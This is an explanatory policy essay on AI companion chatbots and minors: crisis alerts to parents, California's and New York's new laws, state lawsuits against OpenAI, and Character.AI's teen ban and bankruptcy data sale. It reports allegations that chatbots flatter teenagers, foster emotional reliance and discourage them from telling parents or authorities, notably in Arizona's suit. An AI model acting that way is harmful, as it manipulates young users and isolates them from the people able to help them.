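| Who hears | What they can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A parent | Stay with the teenager, make the home safer, arrange treatment | The parent may be asleep, overreact or be the cause of the danger |
| An adult the teenager chose | Talk to someone who already trusts them | The adult may live far away or have no authority to act |
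| A crisis service | Answer at any hour, with training | The teenager has to accept the offer |
| The emergency services | Reach the teenager quickly | They need a location, and a false alarm is frightening |

When a teenager is in acute danger, a parent should normally be told first, because someone has to be physically present and most parents can be. The exception is when the teenager's home isn't safe.

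OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for adults is a working model for letting users choose who is told. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the person the user names has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which includes none of the chat. A school counsellor could fill this role for a 16-year-old who can't turn to her parents.

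An AI companion can refer a teenager to a crisis service without breaching her confidence. She can talk to the service without giving her name, so offering it to everybody who seems distressed does little harm even when the detector is wrong. But a phone number on a screen is easy to ignore. One of the experts in Yu and colleagues' study suggested a direct chat with a human professional to make it easier to seek help. A button that connected a teenager to a counsellor in the same window would do this, and the company could count how many teenagers used it.

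Emergency services should be the last resort because their false alarms are the most harmful. If a mistaken visit did as much harm as a correct alert does good, alerts would stop being worthwhile when 39% of teenagers were silent, rather than 57%. But when a teenager has said she is about to act and nobody answers the phone at home, doing nothing is a much worse mistake for a company than sending help unnecessarily.

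### Telling teenagers the rules first

Ford and colleagues' results suggest that teenagers can accept exceptions to confidentiality if they hear about them in advance. Among students, 62% would return to the doctor who explained the exceptions, compared with 53% for the doctor who never mentioned confidentiality. With groups of this size, the gap could be due to chance. But it is consistent with the rest of the study and with common sense, since a teenager who is told nothing may assume that her parents will hear everything.

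A company should therefore tell a teenager the rules before she links her account, including who reads the chat first and what will never lead to an alert. "If you tell me you're planning to kill yourself, someone may read this chat and tell your mum. If you tell me you hate her, they won't" would work better than a link to a help page. The company would then have to keep this promise, because after a single alert about an ordinary quarrel, the teenager, and probably her friends, would stop believing it.

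It is less obvious whether the chatbot should warn her again when it detects a danger, as Trusted Contact does for adults. OpenAI doesn't describe such a warning for teenagers. A warning lets her tell her parent herself, which is better for both of them than having the company do it. It also lets her claim that she was joking, or unlink the accounts before a reviewer finishes reading. OpenAI says that notifications stop once the accounts are unlinked, so it should make an exception for a review already under way. The warning seems worth the risk for most dangers, but when she may act within minutes, the company should contact someone first and explain afterwards.

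Companies could replace much of this guesswork with figures they already have or could easily collect. They know how many chats their detectors flag, how many their reviewers pass on and how long each step takes. A week after each alert, they could ask the parent whether it was right and what happened next. They could compare how much teenagers write about their feelings in the months before and after linking an account, which would be the first direct measurement of how many fall silent.

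## Barring teenagers or adapting the product

Teen modes, dashboards and crisis alerts are for products that teenagers are allowed to use. Legislators can instead require companies to bar teenagers, or to admit them only with a parent's permission. California and New York have passed detailed laws on AI companions and minors. Character.AI, the best-known company to bar minors from its chats, is now selling itself in bankruptcy court.

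### Three policies

Under exclusion, a company must keep minors out of a product or its riskiest part. Under a consent rule, a minor may use the product if a parent agrees. Under the third policy, minors may use the product without permission, but the law requires the company to make it suitable for them. The table shows roughly how each policy divides responsibility.

| Policy | The company's job | The parent's job | If a 14-year-old comes to harm |
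|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Check ages and refuse minors | None, if the check works | The company is at fust if its check was inadequate |
| Parental consent | Get permission and confirm that it came from a parent | Decide, usually before the child has used the product | The company can point to the parent's decision |
| Duties on the company | Make the product safe enough for minors | Optional settings | The company has to show that it met its duties |

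Requiring parental consent would leave the hardest judgement to parents, who have the least information. The mother of the 15-year-old who wrote to ChatGPT about a quarrel would have to decide whether the chatbot was likely to encourage dependence, which professional testers needed thousands of prompts to judge. She would also decide only once, while OpenAI keeps changing the product. A teenager with an absent or hostile parent might get no access at all.

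Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. But a teenager can use ChatGPT without linking a parent's account, so the rule does little unless the family already talks about using such products.

### California's two laws

SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis line. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists three further duties that applied when a company knew a user was a minor: disclosing that the chatbot was AI, suggesting a break every three hours, and taking reasonable measures against sexually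 explicit content.

Governor Newsom signed a much more demanding law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong expect it to apply to some general assistants as well as companion apps. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that allows minors must do the following from July 2027:

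- Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- Turn off memory between conversations and push notifications by default, and limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.
- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or human, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.
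- Respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by notifying a linked parent or by connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The company must tell the child if it is notifying a parent, and this option isn't open to it if the notice could put the child in serious danger.
- Refrain from selling children's personal information or using their chats to target advertising.

Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must also pay for an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032.

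These rules would change ChatGPT for Teens, which keeps memory on by default. The girl's forty minutes of late-night writing would still fit within the session limit, but ChatGPT could not mention her friend by name the following week unless a parent had turned memory on.

Adam's Law also gives older teenagers slightly more freedom. Parents must be able to block access for a child under 16, but companies don't have to offer this for 16- and 17-year-olds. Those users can also return to a saved conversation without a parent's help, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. This is a small step towards the gradual handover of control that existing dashboards lack.

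Adam's Law removes SB 243's three duties towards minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until July. As the two laws are worded, California will have no rule during those six months requiring companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks, though the suicide protocol will still apply to everyone.

### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It gives parents no role. A company may not provide any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to a user unless it has checked that the user isn't a minor. The text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers:

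- Suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character or has emotions, implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, and deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine.
- Flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago, and putting engagement ahead of safety.
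- Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and producing sexually explicit material.
- Any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

The law applies to any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with narrow exceptions such as customer service. Companies can't take a user's word that they are an adult, and must offer at least one age check that doesn't rely on a government document or that keeps the user anonymous. The text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes an unresolved conflict with a news report of 1 June.

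| | California (Adam's Law) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off by default; a parent can turn it on | No use of personal information from earlier sessions |
| Parents | Can change the defaults | No role |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |

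New York's rules are simpler to state but harder to apply sensibly. Taken literally, they would stop a 14-year-old from practising French with a chatbot that plays a waiter, because the waiter is a fictional human. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes a similar criticism from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

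The memory ban could also hinder crisis detection, because recognising a pattern of vague remarks requires using what a teenager wrote last week about her mental health. California's definition of memory exempts information that a company needs to keep a child safe. New York's text has no such exemption, so the state's attorney general should add one by regulation if the law allows it.

### Why excluding minors costs a company less

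In most of Adam's Law, "operator" means a company that allows children to use its chatbot. A company that keeps minors out therefore mainly has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. It doesn't need parental controls, time limits, risk assessments or audits, but it must still follow the remaining parts of SB 243.

This makes sense, because an adults-only company would gain nothing by building a dashboard for parents whose children can't use the product. But the law gives companies a financial reason to exclude teenagers they could have served safely. The incentive is probably strongest for a company with few teenage customers, because it would have to build all the protections to keep a small part of its income.

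Teenagers who get past the age check on an adults-only product have less protection than those using a product that allows them. A 14-year-old who gives a false age has none of the default limits. Based on the wording of Adam's Law, she also probably can't sue under the part that lets children claim damages, because the duties it covers apply only to companies that allow children. A prosecutor could still sue the company for failing to check her age properly, and she may have claims under other laws.

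The independent audit requirement also covers only companies that admit minors, not those that claim to keep them out, even though keeping them out depends on how well the age check works. Legislators could fix this by requiring the companies that exclude minors to undergo a smaller audit of the age check alone.

### Rules elsewhere

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions throughout the United States. But a year later, Levy described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any publicly available conversational AI service. They expect largely the same techniques to meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

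Other countries have mostly regulated content or conduct. Under Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion services must keep sexual and self-harm material away from minors. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but sets no minimum age for companions. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16, with access from 13 if a parent consents. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covered chatbots that search the web or let users share content, but left out many one-to-one chatbots. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed requiring companies to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship.

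### The eight states' case against OpenAI

States can also try to change a product through the courts. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A win could therefore impose duties on the company without a new statute.

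The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. Nebraska also cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). In the allegation most relevant to families, Arizona claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If Arizona can prove this, OpenAI could hardly argue that keeping teenagers' chats private protects what they tell their parents.

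OpenAI replies that it has already built protections for teenagers and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or similar purposes, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. But that average could include a small group of heavy users. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

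Florida's suit, filed in June, is closer to a consent rule. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the state wants to bar OpenAI from collecting and processing minors' data without parental consent, among other conditions. A chatbot can't reply without processing what a user types, so such an order could in practice require a parent's permission for every teenage account.

### What happened at Character.AI

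After several lawsuits over harm to children, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still read their old chats and make characters and videos. The company also offered them "Stories", which YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes as a choose-your-own-adventure format.

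The company didn't know how many teenagers it was shutting out. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told The Verge that fewer than 10% of users gave their age as under 18, and that the company wouldn't know the real number until a new age-detection model was running. In the same interview, reproduced in techyes.pages.dev's *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, Anand said the share of minors had fallen as restrictions grew. Teenagers may have left, or they may have started giving an earlier birth year.

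No study described here tracked where these teenagers went, but there is some indirect evidence. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes the age restrictions as weakly enforced and cites anecdotal reports that young people still get in. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that people banned from the most popular platforms had sought out less restricted ones, including some of the dozens of do-it-yourself chatbot sites that have appeared since larger companies tightened their rules. One site's developer told the Bureau that it was "scary how much people trust websites and send sensitive data". The Bureau didn't measure how many of these users were teenagers.

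Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to its court papers, the company couldn't cover the cost of running the platform and had large legal fees. 404 Media blamed the app's earlier decline on both the poor economics of AI apps and increased regulation. Losing teenagers' chats may have hurt the business, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the company failed if teenagers really made up less than a tenth of its users.

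Character.AI's bankruptcy created a new danger for the teenagers who had already left. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company planned to sell data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and its $10 million offer put no new limits on how it could use or resell the chats. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed a privacy ombudsman, and that the judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the bid.

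On 2 December the company published better terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, but will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. Adults' chats will move with the platform so that those users can keep using it. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

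The promise about minors is valuable, but it may not cover everything that users wrote as minors. Everyone who was 17 when open-ended chat ended has since turned 18, so their accounts may now count as adult accounts even though they wrote every message as children. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which is a better test than the user's age on the day of the sale.

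The buyer could also receive the accounts of teenagers who gave a false age. If teenagers held 5% of the roughly 18.9 million accounts not registered to minors, that would be about 945,000 accounts. The real share is unknown, and Character.AI's age detection may have identified some of these teenagers.

The company's AI models will also go to the buyer. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them, and that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a model. The US Federal Trade Commission has previously required WW International and Everalbum to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. Jones thinks the court should establish how Character.AI built its models before allowing a sale.

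Adam's Law wouldn't have prevented any of this. Its ban on selling children's data starts in July 2027 and applies only to companies that allow children to use their products. A company that has barred children but kept their chats seems to fall outside the ban, so the ban should also cover data from former users.

### The argument for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion can put their case in four steps:

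1. AI companions can seriously harm teenagers.
2. Companies can't remove this harm by changing the design.
3. Shutting teenagers out protects them from it.
4. Teenagers lose little by being shut out.

They conclude that companies should not offer AI companions to minors.

*The harm is serious.* Several families have lost a child after months of conversations with a chatbot, although the courts haven't decided whether the chatbots caused those deaths. Teenagers describe lost sleep, damaged friendships and unwanted sexual role-play. Nobody knows how common serious harm is, but a rare harm can justify an age limit if it is bad enough, as most people accept for driving.

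However, Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which a ban on companion apps alone would not have covered. Extending the ban to ChatGPT would shut millions of teenagers out of a tool they use for homework.

The best evidence that design can't remove the harms of AI companions is that companies have tried and partly failed. The audit of ChatGPT for Teens found no improvement on friendship, but the chatbot refused most romantic role-play, so design can remove some harms. An audit of a product launched in August 2026 also can't show what designers will be able to do in five years.

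The claim is much more convincing when customers pay for a companion that says it loves and misses them. Attachment is then the purpose of the product, and a company that removed it would have little left to sell.

Excluding teenagers may also reduce the pressure on companies to improve the design. Jain, a critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, objects that Character.AI's ban "doesn't change any of the incentives" because some adults are vulnerable to the same manipulation. A lonely 17-year-old would also get access to the unchanged product when she turned 18.

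Barring teenagers can work only as well as the age check. In the trial Australia ran before introducing its minimum age of 16 for social media, face checks set at exactly 16 let through 59% of 14-year-olds on average. Checks with a larger margin do better, but a teenager can still ask an older friend to take the check for them or use a site that has none.

Exclusion doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile, since it only has to do better than adapting the product. Let *g* be the share of teenage users who get in as adults and face the original level of harm, *w* the share who move to another product, *r* how harmful that product is compared with the original, and *p* the share of harm that a teen mode would remove. If nobody evades the teen mode, exclusion leaves less harm when:

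*g + rw < 1 − p*

As an invented example, suppose 20% of teenagers get around a ban by posing as adults, and other products are twice as harmful as the adult version of this one. If a teen mode removes 60% of the harm, exclusion is better only if fewer than 10% of teenagers move to those other products. If the teen mode removes 20%, exclusion is better if fewer than 30% move. The case for exclusion therefore depends on how well the teen mode works as well as on how many teenagers evade the ban. The comparison is slightly unfair to exclusion because some teenagers would evade the teen mode too.

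The claim that teenagers lose little is the weakest step in the argument for barring them. Governor Newsom rejected it when he vetoed AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have kept minors from companion chatbots capable of certain harms. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), written by researchers and published in The Week, adds that Character.AI's ban ended creative and playful experiments along with the dangerous conversations.

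The loss varies greatly between teenagers. A 13-year-old who has never used a companion probably loses little, since most young people would take a problem to a person first. A 16-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for a year may lose something she relies on. The young users whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied wanted time to adjust and a replacement for what they were losing.

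Barring teenagers therefore makes sense for some products but not others. Minors have little to gain from a chatbot built to act as a romantic partner, and its makers can't easily remove the danger, so excluding them is reasonable even if some still get in. Excluding them from ChatGPT is a poor policy. A girl who uses it to study chemistry and to talk about a quarrel late at night would lose both uses, and regulators can directly address most of what worries people about the late-night conversations.

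A company that excludes teenagers still has responsibilities to those already attached to their AI companions. It should stop accepting new minors at once but give existing teenage users a few months' notice, a copy of their chats and the number of a crisis line. Once they have left, it should delete all their data that it isn't legally required to keep, so that the data can't be sold later.
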